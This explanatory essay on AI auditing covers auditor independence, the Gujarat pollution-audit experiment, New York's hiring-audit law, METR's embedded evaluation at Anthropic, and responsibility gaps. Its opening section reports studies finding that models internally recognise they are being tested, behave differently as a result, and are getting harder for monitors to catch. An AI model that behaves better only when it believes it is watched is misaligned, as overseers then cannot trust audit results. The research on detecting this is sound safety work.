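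*Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that Anthropic has measured how often awareness of being tested influences Mythos 5.2. In 43% of the transcripts from Anthropic's automated audit, the model's internal data linked this awareness to a concrete choice (compared with 36% for Claude Opus 5.5). But cheema complains that Anthropic says little or nothing about whether the awareness made the model behave better or worse, or by how much. Without that information, an outsider can't correct the audit's results for the effect of this awareness.

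White-box access can reveal information inside a model that doesn't appear in its output. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) trained one copy of a language model to describe the original's internal numbers in English, and another to reconstruct the numbers from the description. A better reconstruction requires a more informative description. In a pre-release audit of Claude Opus 4.6, this method found cases in which the model internally represented its situation as a test but didn't mention this in its output. The training doesn't directly reward truthful descriptions, so the researchers confirmed these findings with other methods.

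Researchers can also alter a model's internal numbers while it runs, which is called steering. If the model starts to misbehave when they weaken the signs of test awareness, its earlier good behaviour may have been partly a response to the test. The misbehaviour could also be a side effect, because steering may disturb other parts of the model's processing.

Apollo Research (2026) argues that outside evaluators need white-box access for this kind of work, because without it governments and third parties may soon struggle to verify claims about the most dangerous failures. Apollo is an outside evaluator, so it has a stake in the question, but the results from Opus 4.6 support its argument. Reading a model's reasoning is also becoming a less reliable substitute for white-box access. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, by researchers at the UK institute (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues,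 2026), reports that many of the properties that help a monitor catch a misbehaving AI agent are weakening, some faster than the researchers had expected.

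## Who chooses, pays and checks the auditor

An auditor with full access can still write a misleading report, perhaps because they would lose the client if they wrote an honest one. How likely this is depends on who selects the auditor, who pays, who decides what the audit covers, who may publish the findings, and who can punish the auditor for bad work. The table compares the main kinds of auditor on these points.

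| | Selects | Pays | Sets the scope | Decides on publication | Disciplines the auditor |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Internal team | Company | Company | Company | Company | Company |
| Hired firm | Company | Company | The contract | Usually the company | An accreditor or professional body, if there is one |
| EU notified body | Provider, from an approved list | Provider | The law | The certificate is open, most of the evidence is not | The national authority that approved it |
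| Regulator | The law | Taxpayers or a levy | The law and the regulator | The regulator, within secrecy rules | Legislature and courts |
| Uninvited researchers | Themselves | A university, donor or newspaper | Themselves, as far as their access goes | Themselves | Editors, other researchers, libel courts |

A company that advertises an "independent" audit may mean only that the auditors were not its employees. It may still have chosen and paid them, written the contract to exclude anything likely to embarrass it, and kept the report to itself.

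Auditors with more independence often have less access. An internal team can read every file, but its managers can suppress its report. ProPublica's reporters were independent of the company that sold COMPAS, but they never saw the tool's formula. The Michigan researchers who tested Epic's sepsis model partly avoided this problem because their university's hospital held the patient records.

### Self-assessment under the EU's AI Act

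Before a high-risk system goes on the EU market, the AI Act will require a conformity assessment, a check that the system meets the Act's requirements. In seven of the eight areas in Annex III, the provider does the assessment itself. It reviews its own quality management and technical documentation, signs a declaration that the system conforms, and adds the CE mark. A company could therefore sell a welfare office a model for deciding on benefits without any outsider having examined it.

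The eighth area is biometrics, such as face recognition. In this area, the provider needs an assessment by a notified body unless it has fully applied the EU's harmonised standards. A notified body is an organisation, often a private company, that a national authority has approved to assess products. The sepsis alarm would normally need this assessment too, because EU medical-device law already requires it for most software of this kind. The provider usually chooses the notified body and pays its fees, but must declare that it has not applied to another one at the same time.

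Lawmakers relied on self-assessment because few certifiers had any experience with AI, and a compulsory check by people who don't understand the technology would have delayed products without catching much. Authorities can still inspect a system once it is on sale and fine its provider. The European Commission can also extend the use of notified bodies to the other seven areas without new legislation, but it has to consider whether there are enough of these bodies.

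Notified bodies can also miss fraud. For years, the French company PIP filled breast implants with cheap industrial silicone while the German certifier TÜV Rheinland approved its quality system. The certifier announced its visits in advance, so PIP could hide the industrial silicone. French health authorities uncovered the fraud in 2010.

### The Gujarat experiment

The best evidence that selection and payment matter comes from pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat. In 1996, the state's High Court introduced yearly audits of plants likely to pollute heavily. Each plant hired and paid its own auditor. The rules were strict on paper. Auditors had to requalify every two years, a firm could audit the same plant for at most three years in a row, and an auditor could lose their licence for an inaccurate report. But plants could buy an audit for as little as $200 to $300, which was less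 than it cost to take pollution readings, so some auditors presumably never took them.

Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested a different system together with the state's pollution regulator. Their two-year experiment covered all 473 plants in two industrial regions that had to hire a private auditor. They randomly chose half of the plants in each region for the new system, and the rest carried on as before. Under the new system:

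- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to accept that auditor.
- The auditor received a flat fee from a central pool, high enough to cover the measurements and leave a modest profit.
- Technical agencies made unannounced visits to repeat some of the measurements. Auditors knew that each reading had a 20% chance of such a "back-check", but not which readings the agencies would choose.
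- In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings matched the back-checks.

Near the end of the experiment, the agencies also took back-check readings at a sample of the ordinary plants, so the researchers could compare reports with measurements in both groups. At the ordinary plants, 29% of audits falsely reported a reading as within the legal limit, and many of the reported values were just below it. At plants under the new system, the rate of false reports was 23 percentage points lower, at about 6%, a reduction of 80%.

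Some auditors worked for plants in both groups at the same time. The improvement remained when the researchers compared each auditor's reports under the two systems, so it was not just a result of the new system attracting more honest people.

About six months after the last audit visit, the plants with the new audits were also polluting less, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations. If readings follow a bell curve, that is like moving a plant from the middle of the pollution ranking to the 42nd percentile. The dirtiest plants made the largest cuts, probably because the regulator kept its harshest penalties for plants far above the limit.

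Duflo and colleagues introduced all four changes together, so the experiment can't show how much each one contributed. They have some non-experimental evidence that paying for accuracy helped by itself. A government that copied only the random assignment might achieve much less.

They also cite a comparison of two credit rating agencies that fits their findings. Companies paid one agency for their own ratings, while investors paid the other. The agencies' ratings differed more when the company-paid agency seemed to have more business at stake.

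### How far the result carries over to AI

Duflo and colleagues warn that their findings may not apply to other sectors. AI audits can have the same basic conflict of interest, since a supplier that chooses its auditor can replace one who writes an unfavorable report. But the remedy they tested depended on conditions that only some AI audits meet.

A back-check needs something a second person can measure. An agency can sample the same chimney two weeks later, and a second auditor can rerun the sepsis software on a fifth of the stored cases. But two honest auditors could disagree about whether a company handles catastrophic risks well, so a mismatch between their reports would not show that either had cheated.

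Back-checks also work better when each auditor has many clients. An audit team in Gujarat could take on up to 15 plants a year. If each plant had a 20% chance of a back-check, a team that falsified all 15 reports would have about a 3.5% chance (0.8^15) of escaping detection. A team whose only client was a large AI company would have an 80% chance, so a regulator would have to back-check nearly every audit to catch it as reliably.

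Random assignment requires enough interchangeable auditors to choose from. If only three teams in the world can audit the most advanced models, and one of them has just worked for a competitor, only two are left. Even so, a company required to accept its assigned team could not dismiss that team over an unwelcome report.

The plants probably cut their emissions because they expected the regulator to read the reports and act on them. Honest AI audits would not have the same effect in a country where no authority reads and acts on them.

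The Gujarat design therefore seems to suit AI in hospitals, banks and welfare offices better than it suits the most advanced models. Many systems in these settings do similar jobs, and auditors can check much of their performance by counting. Suppliers could pay a levy into a common pool, and a regulator could assign the auditors. Lawmakers have not usually adopted this design. New York City, for example, requires audits of hiring software but lets companies hire the auditor.

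### Accredited firms, government inspectors and embedded evaluators

In US financial auditing, companies hire private accountants, but since the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 a nonprofit oversight body has decided who may audit public companies, and it can investigate and fine auditors. A similar market in AI audits could grow quickly, because firms that already check cybersecurity or accounts could hire technical staff. *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits*, an article by the Transparency Coalition, a US campaign group, adds that auditors risk their reputation with every report. Its example is Arthur Andersen, which collapsed after approving the accounts of the energy company Enron, although that risk hadn't stopped Andersen from approving them.

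Clients still choose their auditors under this model, so they can look for a lenient firm. The threat of losing a licence may not prevent this, since Gujarat's auditors faced it too. When Congress debated the 2002 law, three former chairmen of the US financial regulator wanted to make companies change auditors regularly, but Congress did not require it. Anthropic proposed a more ambitious remedy for AI in June 2026. According to The Decoder, its policy framework would require developers of the most powerful models to hire an evaluator with no financial ties to them, and would have evaluators rated and assigned to prevent "evaluator shopping".

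Standards can at least exclude incompetent auditors. ISO/IEC 42006, published in 2025, sets requirements for organisations that certify companies' AI management systems, which are the policies and procedures described in ISO/IEC 42001. It covers what auditors must know about AI and how much time they should spend on an audit. It builds on a general standard for certifiers, which bars them from advising the clients they certify and requires an auditor who has advised a company to wait two years before auditing it. Accreditation bodies check whether certifiers follow these rules. The company still selects and pays the certifier, and the certificate covers the company's management system, not any particular model.

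Government inspectors have no client to lose, and the law can give them powers that a hired firm's contract rarely will, such as entering a building, demanding files or stopping a product. But qualified inspectors are hard to find. In Krywko's *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*, Maurice Chiodo, who says he has audited around 30 AI companies, argues that an audit team needs an expert for every role in the development team. People with these skills can usually earn far more by building AI. Inspectors may also go easy on companies that they hope to work for or that their government regards as national champions. In Gujarat, where the regulator was responsible for about 20,000 plants, the High Court introduced private audits after government inspections had seemed to fail.

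Embedded evaluators work inside a company for months, with much the same access as its staff. In a September 2026 essay, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed them for all companies that build the most advanced models, comparing them to the supervisors whom regulators place in banks. Evaluators can then follow a model through its training and ask engineers what a file means. That would address Chiodo's complaint about getting documents without people to explain them, but he dislikes this proposal too. He tells Krywko that evaluators who share an office and Friday drinks with the staff will find it hard to criticise them. The legal scholar Lilian Edwards calls the arrangement "an absolute recipe for cultural capture".

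Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, disputes the comparison with banks because a bank cannot dismiss its supervisor, whereas Anthropic can revoke any authority held over it by METR, the US nonprofit that Amodei named as a possible evaluator. This objection seems more serious than the one about friendships, which a company can reduce by rotating the evaluators, because rotation would not give them a right to stay. A public body could give them that right by employing the embedded evaluators itself, if it could recruit them.

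### The White House accord and three state laws

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and executives of six AI companies signed the two-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies agreed to set up internal controls and an internal team to check them, according to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026). They also agreed that an independent external auditor or evaluator would assess whether the controls work, and that an independent committee of each company's board would receive the reports. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summed up part of the terms as "police yourselves". The accord is voluntary, although Trump called it morally binding.

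The six companies (SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic) later agreed on dates, listed in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026). They are to hire the external auditor by 31 December 2026 and have minimum internal standards for their technical safety controls in place by 31 January 2027. An auditor could therefore start work a month before there are any standards to audit against, and each company will write its own standards. There is no deadline for finishing the audit.

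The accord lets the company choose and hire its auditor, so the company will presumably pay. The reports go to the company's board committee, and Mascellino mentions no duty to publish them. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, complains that the accord does not define who is qualified to do the assessments, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. A firm could help design a company's safety controls and then declare them sound. Desai's company sells AI assessments and might gain from stricter entry rules, but the example shows a real gap.

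Three US states passed measures on AI audits in 2026, and the Transparency Coalition summarises them:

- Illinois requires developers of the most advanced models to have an independent third-party audit every year. The law (SB 315) also has rules on auditors' access, on keeping the results and on publishing them.
- California passed two measures that regulate auditors. SB 813 asks a state agency to convene working groups on standards for them. AB 1405 creates a public register and bans anyone who is not on it from offering or conducting an AI audit.
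- Virginia's HB 797 tells a state commission to study how to license AI auditors and recommend legislation, which could lead to a bill in early 2027.

Of the three states, only Illinois requires audits. The Transparency Coalition describes no rule in any of them that stops developers from choosing or paying their own auditors. California's register would let the state discipline auditors if it can remove bad ones from the list, but the regulator in Gujarat could also remove bad auditors.

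### METR's work inside Anthropic

Anthropic has begun to put Amodei's proposal into practice. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that a team from METR had started to receive employee-like access. Anthropic chose METR, which will publish the results of its risk assessments. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the six evaluators work in Anthropic's offices on company equipment.

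Anthropic can redact information that is security-sensitive, legally privileged or proprietary, but under Amodei's terms it may not remove a finding merely for being unfavourable. Chiodo thinks a company that reserves any right to redact has "already lost the game in terms of safety".

Anthropic states that evaluators should not hold equity in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially or operationally. METR took no money for the assessment it published in November, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). It did receive free tokens to use Anthropic's models. METR's home page lists OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon as past partners that have also provided access and tokens. An evaluator that refuses money may still want to stay on good terms with these companies because it can't study their unreleased models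 without their permission.

METR has also disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works in a research centre that hosts some of those employees. Gyges argues that an accountant with such ties would probably have to withdraw from an audit. Anthropic's June framework would deal with part of this problem, because under an assignment system Anthropic would not have picked its own evaluator.

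For the November assessment, the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff spent eleven weeks studying how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. They held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data on benchmarks, computing power and staffing. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though they would not be surprised if it were 1.3 or 3 times as fast.

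METR also compared Anthropic's private and public statements, which an outsider with only the public report could not have done. Anthropic's public August risk report put the speed-up from AI at less than a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version was less certain and called it plausible that the overall speed-up exceeded two. METR calculated from figures in the private version that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied a speed-up of 1.97. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risks from the models of mid-July were low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

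In May, METR (2026) had already published its view that the equivalent part of Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion. Social ties have not stopped METR from criticising Anthropic in public.

The redactions are harder to assess. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the evaluators could freely share their highest-level conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence they had found most informative for those conclusions. METR had the right to disclose that there were redactions and whether its findings depended on them. It did both, and added a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. It also notes that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. Readers can't check whether METR chose a sensible one, so they have to rely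 on its competence and independence.

Anthropic said the redactions were meant to protect confidential information that could speed up other AI developers. This is a reasonable concern for anyone who thinks AI is advancing too fast. But Anthropic also has a commercial interest in keeping this information secret, and it decides what to remove. A regulator or a second evaluator could read the unredacted report to test METR's reasoning and judge whether each redaction was necessary.

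## Whether audits change what organisations do

Even an honest report by a well-informed auditor improves nothing by itself. For an audit to change a reluctant organisation, four things have to happen in turn:

1. The audit finds a real fault.
2. Someone with power over the organisation learns of it.
3. That person or body can impose a cost on the organisation, such as a fine, a lost contract or bad publicity.
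4. The organisation repairs the fault, and not just its appearance.

An auditor might find that the hospital's threshold of 0.40 misses too many sepsis patients, and a regulator who reads the report might threaten the hospital's licence. The hospital could then lower the threshold to catch more of them. It could also narrow its definition of sepsis, which would reduce the number of recorded misses without catching any more patients.

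If each of the four steps succeeds 80% of the time once the earlier ones have, all four succeed about 41% of the time (0.8^4). An organisation that wants to know about its faults may fix them without steps 2 and 3, but auditors can't count on that.

### The face-analysis audits of 2017 and 2018

In May 2017, the researchers Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested software from IBM, Microsoft and the Chinese company Megvii that guessed whether the person in a photograph was a man or a woman. Their study, *Gender Shades*, used photographs of similar numbers of darker-skinned and lighter-skinned members of parliament. All three products did worst on darker-skinned women. The researchers sent the results to the companies in December 2017 and published them, with the companies' names, in February 2018.

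*Actionable Auditing* (Raji and Buolamwini, 2019) repeated the first audit's test in August 2018 and added two companies, Amazon and Kairos. In the table, the gap is the difference in error rates between the groups on which the software did worst and best.

| | Overall error, 2017 | Overall error, 2018 | Gap, 2017 | Gap, 2018 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| IBM | 12.1% | 4.4% | 34.4 points | 16.7 points |
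| Megvii | 9.9% | 1.6% | 33.7 points | 3.6 points |
| Microsoft | 6.2% | 0.5% | 20.8 points | 1.5 points |
| Amazon | Not tested | 8.7% | Not tested | 31.4 points |
| Kairos | Not tested | 6.6% | Not tested | 22.5 points |

The audit probably caused at least part of the improvement. IBM and Microsoft both referred to it when they released their new versions, and IBM's came only 66 days after the researchers sent out their results. The pressure came from the press and from competition, since customers could now see which of the three products did worst, and no regulator had to step in.

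The comparison with Amazon and Kairos is weaker evidence than it looks because there are no 2017 figures for either company. They may have improved more slowly than the others, or they may have started from a worse position.

The case also shows how hard it is to judge the fourth step. IBM ran its own version of the test and reported an error rate of 3.46% for darker-skinned women, whereas Raji and Buolamwini found 16.97%. IBM had counted only the answers in which its software was at least 99% confident.

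The repair was also narrow. In 2019, the US standards institute NIST tested 189 algorithms for face recognition, a different task in which software decides whether two photographs show the same person. Depending on the algorithm, false matches were 10 to 100 times as common for Asian and African American faces as for white ones. IBM also tried to fix its data by compiling a large set of faces from the photo-sharing site Flickr without the consent of the people pictured.

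### New York City's hiring law

Since July 2023, New York City's Local Law 144 has barred employers from using certain automated hiring tools unless an independent auditor has checked them for race and gender bias within the past year. Employers must also publish a summary of the audit and tell candidates that they use the tool. Fines range from $500 to $1,500 per violation per day.

The auditor calculates an impact ratio for each group, which is the share of that group the tool selects divided by the share for the group it selects most often. If a tool advances 50% of men and 35% of women, the ratio for women is 0.7. US regulators use 0.8 as a rule of thumb, and a lower ratio can prompt them to look for discrimination. But Local Law 144 sets no minimum, so an employer could publish a ratio of 0.5 and keep using the tool.

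For *Null Compliance* (2024), 155 Cornell University students searched for employers' audits and candidate notices in autumn 2023 as a job seeker might, spending up to half an hour on each employer. They found audits for 18 of the 391 employers and notices for 13. Among the 267 employers with open jobs in New York City, they found audits for 14 and notices for 12.

This doesn't mean that the rest broke the law. An employer with nothing on its website might:

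- not use such a tool
- not know about the law
- have decided that the law doesn't cover its tool
- still be looking for an auditor
- be hiding an audit it has paid for
- send its notices to candidates by email or post
- have put the documents where nobody could find them

Some of these would be breaches and others would not, and an outsider can't tell them apart. The study calls this situation "null compliance".

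The law's definition of a hiring tool makes the problem worse. It covers software only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. Each employer judges whether its own use meets this definition. Two employers could therefore use the same software on the same kind of applicants, and only one would need an audit. Of the 26 employers that answered the researchers' questions, 23 said the law did not apply to them.

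The audits that employers published look suspiciously good. Only 9 of their 386 impact ratios were below 0.8. Yet auditors interviewed for a companion study said that many of the tools on the market, perhaps most, fall below that level, and that some clients had paid for an audit and then not published it. One employer had taken down a report with low ratios before the students began their search. Auditors could also leave out groups that made up less than 2% of the data, which removed a fifth of the ratios, most of them for indigenous groups.

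Hiding a bad result can be rational under this law. *Null Compliance* puts the maximum fine at $547,500 a year, while a published ratio of 0.6 could become evidence in a far more expensive discrimination case.

Enforcement was weak too. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) summarises a December 2025 review in which the New York State Comptroller, the state's chief auditor, called the city's enforcement "ineffective". The responsible city agency mostly waited for complaints, but 75% of the Comptroller's test calls about hiring tools to the city's hotline never reached it. The agency examined 32 published audits and found one problem, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems in the same audits.

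The agency agreed to most of the Comptroller's recommendations, including interviews with employers and demonstrations of their tools. It has a new commissioner, Sam Levine, who used to run consumer protection at the US Federal Trade Commission. According to WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026), the agency now has more money, more staff and a new research division, and algorithmic decisions are among its priorities. The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections* reports that Levine's AI strategy emphasises enforcing existing laws.

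More inspectors would make a fine more likely, which strengthens the third step. They would help less with the second step as long as employers decide for themselves whether the law covers them. The city has a similar problem with its own AI. It relies on its agencies to report which AI tools they use, according to a state audit covered in Route Fifty's *State audit finds room for improvement in NYC’s AI governance* (2026).

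### How AI companies respond to outside evaluations

No law like New York's requires most outside tests of the most advanced models. *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?*, published by Harvard University's Belfer Center in November 2026, examines what companies do with the results. The Harvard team collected 449 reports from government institutes, academics and evaluation organisations, which contained 1,120 separate findings about such models.

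The researchers then narrowed these down to 211 adverse findings that concerned an identifiable model or developer and could be a safety hazard under the developers' own published frameworks. Of these, 179 met the researchers' preset criteria for significant risk. For each one, they looked for a public statement in which the company described a specific and proportionate remedy, such as a changed model, a new safeguard or restricted access, and credited the finding for it. They found none for 154 of the 179, or 86%.

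The study measures how often outsiders can see from public information that a company responded, which is seldom. The 86% may therefore include problems that companies fixed quietly, either to avoid alerting attackers or because their own staff had found the flaw first. A company might also announce a remedy that doesn't work.

That fits poorly with companies' praise for such tests. OpenAI, for example, says in *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) that these tests "play a critical role" in safety. If they do, companies could show it by publishing a reply to each serious finding, even if the reply only explains why they disagree.

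The third step seems to be the weakest here. The researchers found that 40 of the 211 adverse findings had some effect on policy, but only one case involved binding action. After comparing evaluators with oversight bodies for food, drugs, energy, transport and finance, they recommend formal procedures for companies to respond to findings and for someone to verify the fixes.

*Why AI evaluation regimes are bad*, an essay by a writer from the campaign group ControlAI, goes further and argues that evaluations do harm because they move the burden of proof away from AI companies. If a model counts as acceptable until an outsider shows it is dangerous, a company benefits whenever outsiders run out of time or money. This is a fair objection to voluntary testing after release. It applies less to a rule that a model must pass a test before release, because any delay then hurts the company.

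Developers also do most of the testing themselves. *Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?* examined 75 system cards, the reports that developers publish about their models, and found that 68% of the 519 evaluations in them were internal. When a company finds a fault through its own testing, outsiders may never learn about it or whether anyone fixed it.

### Why many AI audits lead to nothing

For *AI auditing* (2024), Birhane, Steed and colleagues collected 341 academic papers from 2018 to 2022 and studied the work of journalists, campaign groups, government bodies, law firms and consultancies. They conclude that only some audits lead to consequences for the organisations concerned.

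Many academic audits stop after the first step. The researchers want to publish a paper and rarely demand a particular change or work with the people a system has harmed. Among the abstracts of papers that audited a product, model or algorithm, 32.5% mentioned bias but only 14% mentioned accountability.

Consultancies work more closely with the companies that could fix the problems, but those companies are their clients. The hiring-software company HireVue commissioned an audit from the consultancy ORCAA and set the audit's scope. Critics then accused HireVue of misrepresenting the results. HireVue did stop using facial analysis, but only after a privacy group complained to the Federal Trade Commission. The case resembles what Kun describes as audit-washing, in which powerful organisations use audits to appear accountable.

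Birhane and colleagues found that journalists' audits had the largest effects, followed by those of campaign groups. Reporting by the news outlets ProPublica and The Markup contributed to a settlement with the US Department of Justice that required Facebook to stop using an advertising tool for housing. Idaho used an algorithm to calculate cuts to support for people with developmental disabilities, and the American Civil Liberties Union won a court order against the cuts. Britain's data protection regulator fined TikTok £12.7 million for misusing children's data.

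Some researchers argue that an audit's target, goals and publicity matter more than its timing or whether the auditor works for the company. Audits tend to work better when auditors name a specific product and demand a specific change, because a company can easily agree with a vague criticism and do nothing.

This explanation is more convincing than Birhane and colleagues' ranking of professions. Outside academia, they examined some of the best-known organisations, including two of the most prominent news outlets. Those outlets are well known partly because their investigations had consequences, and investigations by ordinary newspapers might have led to much less change. Birhane and colleagues also acknowledge that academic audits can take years to have an effect.

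### Michael Power's criticism of auditing

Auditors of a large organisation usually can't check the work itself, so they check the systems that are supposed to control it. In *The Audit Society* (1997), the British accounting scholar Michael Power worried that the organisation then learns to produce whatever makes those systems easy to audit.

Power described two ways in which audits can fail while still reassuring the public. In the first, a compliance office writes the documents and everyone else carries on as before. In the second, the documents make the work worse, because staff concentrate on what the auditor can count.

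Suppose an auditor tells the hospital to review its alarm threshold every month. A committee meets each month and records "threshold reviewed, no change". A year later, the auditor finds twelve sets of minutes and marks the fault as repaired, although nobody has counted the patients whom the software missed. New York's law has also produced paperwork that lacks the relevant measurements. One of the bias audits that the students found contained no impact ratios for race or ethnicity.

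Producing the paperwork can itself make an organisation look at what it is doing. *Null Compliance* is very critical of New York's law, but concludes that the law could still work by making employers "pause, measure and record outcomes" and ask whether they need the tools. One employer told the researchers that it had stopped using the tools for jobs in the city. This may not have reduced discrimination, because the managers who now read the applications may be more biased than the software, and nobody could find out without records.

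Power's criticism is strongest against audits that look only at procedures, such as those that certify a company's management system. It has less force against audits that measure results and later remeasure them. In the Gujarat experiment, inspectors took readings at the plants, and pollution fell. Measurements can also be misleading, as IBM's 3.46% was, so the audited organisation shouldn't decide what counts as an error.

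### What the successful audits share

In the face-analysis and Gujarat cases, auditors measured a specific fault at named companies or plants, someone outside could penalise them for it, and independent people later measured it again. The Facebook settlement also provided for an independent reviewer.

Pressure to act on an audit can come from customers as well as regulators. IBM's customers could switch to Microsoft, and that threat may have been enough to make IBM act. But hospital patients can't choose which sepsis alarm monitors them, and benefits claimants can't take their claims to a different welfare agency. Audits of critical systems therefore probably depend more on regulators and courts to bring about change than the face-analysis case suggests.

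There is little direct evidence from safety-critical uses of AI. Software that guesses a person's gender isn't critical in itself, and the Gujarat plants did not involve AI. Birhane and colleagues count a journalistic audit of an algorithm for allocating liver transplants as a success, but give no figures on how patients fared afterwards.

Epic's sepsis model is perhaps the closest case, because a better version followed the critical Michigan study, though Epic may already have been working on it. Even if the study did prompt the new version, many organisations were still using the original years later.

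A health authority could gather better evidence fairly cheaply. If it can't audit every hospital's sepsis alarm in the same year, it could choose at random which hospitals to audit first, then compare how many cases are missed there and at the hospitals not yet audited.

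## Whether AI can leave a harm with no one responsible

An audit may find that nobody did anything wrong. Suppose that on the night the patient died, the hospital's threshold was correct, every laboratory feed worked, and the supplier had tested the software properly. The model gave a low score because this patient's sepsis was unlike the cases in its training data. Some philosophers think that in such cases no one may be responsible for the harm, and they call this a responsibility gap.

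### Matthias's argument and Sparrow's weapon

Matthias explains in *The responsibility gap* (2004) that people usually know whom to blame when an ordinary machine causes harm. If a woman burns down her house with a candle, she is responsible, because she knew how candles behave. If the candle explodes, the manufacturer is responsible. A machine's operating manual describes what the machine will do, which gives users control over it.

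A manual can't do this for a machine that keeps learning. Matthias imagines a robot dog that discovers that galloping saves its battery, and then runs into a child. The manufacturer didn't program it to gallop, and the parents had no reason to expect it. The argument runs as follows:

1. A person is responsible for an outcome only if they knew the relevant facts and had control over what happened.
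2. For some outcomes of learning systems, neither the makers nor the users have this knowledge and control.
3. The system itself cannot be responsible.
4. Therefore, no one is responsible for those outcomes.

Matthias mostly defends the second premise. A programmer who writes every line of a program can find and correct any error, but someone who trains a neural network can test what it has learned without being able to read it. If the network keeps learning in use, its behaviour also changes after the tests, and it has to make mistakes to improve. The sepsis model is an easier case than the robot dog because it stays the same between updates, but nobody can predict its score for every patient.

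*Killer robots* (Sparrow, 2007) also defends the third premise. In its example, an autonomous weapon bombs soldiers who are trying to surrender. The programmers may have warned the army that the weapon could pick the wrong target, and blaming them for its choices would be like blaming parents for what their adult children do. The commander sent the weapon out but didn't choose the target. Nobody can punish the weapon, because punishment requires suffering and the weapon can't suffer.

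Sparrow adds the moral premise that a war is just only if someone can be responsible for the deaths in it, and he concludes that armies should not use such weapons. He accepts that any war includes some accidents for which no one is responsible, but he objects to weapons that typically produce them.

*How AI Systems Can Be Blameworthy* disputes the third premise, and the philosopher Christian List has suggested that AI systems could bear responsibility as organisations do. But blaming software would do little for the patient's family, so the replies to the first two premises matter more in practice.

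### Responsibility for a risk

*Do GenAI avatars open new responsibility gaps?* lists Himmelreich, Königs and Tigard among the philosophers who challenge the gap or deny that it exists. One reply is that people can control a risk without controlling the particular outcome. If the software catches nine in ten sepsis cases and the hospital treats 300 such patients a year, the hospital should expect about 30 misses, though it can't know which patients they will be. Because it might reduce the number to 15 by lowering the threshold or having nurses check frail patients with low scores, it is responsible for accepting 30.

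Matthias anticipates this reply. He argues that a statistic, such as 97% of lifts working almost perfectly, doesn't guarantee that a machine won't err, and so doesn't settle who is responsible when it does. But a surgeon who performs an operation with a 2% death rate can't predict which patients will die either, and still has to justify operating on each of them.

Sparrow instead argues that an autonomous weapon differs from a merely inaccurate one because it chooses its own targets and its orders don't determine the choice. Officers who fire artillery accept that some shells will land off target, and they are responsible for the deaths those shells cause. Sparrow's argument requires a machine that chooses in a demanding sense, which he admits "must remain somewhat mysterious". The sepsis model doesn't seem to choose anything in that sense.

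The gap argument is stronger for risks that nobody could have estimated. If the testers had no reason to suspect that the software would fail on a certain kind of patient, the hospital never knowingly accepted that risk. The philosophers Thomas Simpson and Vincent Müller compare such failures to the collapse of a bridge whose builders took every reasonable precaution, where society accepts that nobody is to blame.

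Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021), in *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence*, agree that some gaps are acceptable. But they object that people disagree about what counts as a reasonable precaution with AI. They also don't want engineers alone to decide this, and note that courts have become less willing to let doctors alone define medical negligence.

Even a blameless person may owe an explanation. Kiener (2024), in *AI and Responsibility*, discusses a lorry driver who runs over a child through no fault of his own. The driver would wrong the parents if he shrugged this off as bad luck, because they are entitled to ask what happened and whether he took care. Kiener concludes that people must answer for a harm if they caused it and had an obligation to guard against harm of that kind. On this view, AI produces an abundance of responsibility rather than a gap, and the software's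 engineers, its testers and the hospital's managers may all have to answer for the patient's death.

A finding of "no fault" therefore shouldn't end the discussion of responsibility, although this doesn't refute Matthias's argument about blame. A dozen people might sincerely tell the family "I did my best", and Kiener acknowledges that such abundance is hard to deal with in practice.

### Accepting responsibility in advance

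Someone can also agree beforehand to be responsible for whatever a system does. In *Bridging the responsibility gap in automated warfare*, Champagne and Tonkens (2015) propose that a person accept responsibility for a machine's unpredictable acts in exchange for the prestige of an office. A hospital could require its medical director to agree in writing to be responsible for the sepsis software on these terms.

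A defender of the gap can reply that signing doesn't give the medical director control. Someone who guarantees a friend's loan has to repay it if the friend doesn't, but hasn't done anything wrong. Similarly, the director could owe the family an explanation, an apology or a resignation without deserving blame for the death. Responsibility without blame may be enough for many purposes. But the arrangement unfairly makes the director a scapegoat unless they knew the software's error rate, were free to refuse and can switch the software off.

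An organisation can accept responsibility more easily than an individual. Schulzke, in *Autonomous weapons and distributed responsibility*, argues against Sparrow that the military chain of command already provides a way to determine who is responsible for autonomous weapons. A hospital can also have information that no single employee has, such as that one ward is short of nurses and another department has just changed its laboratory equipment.

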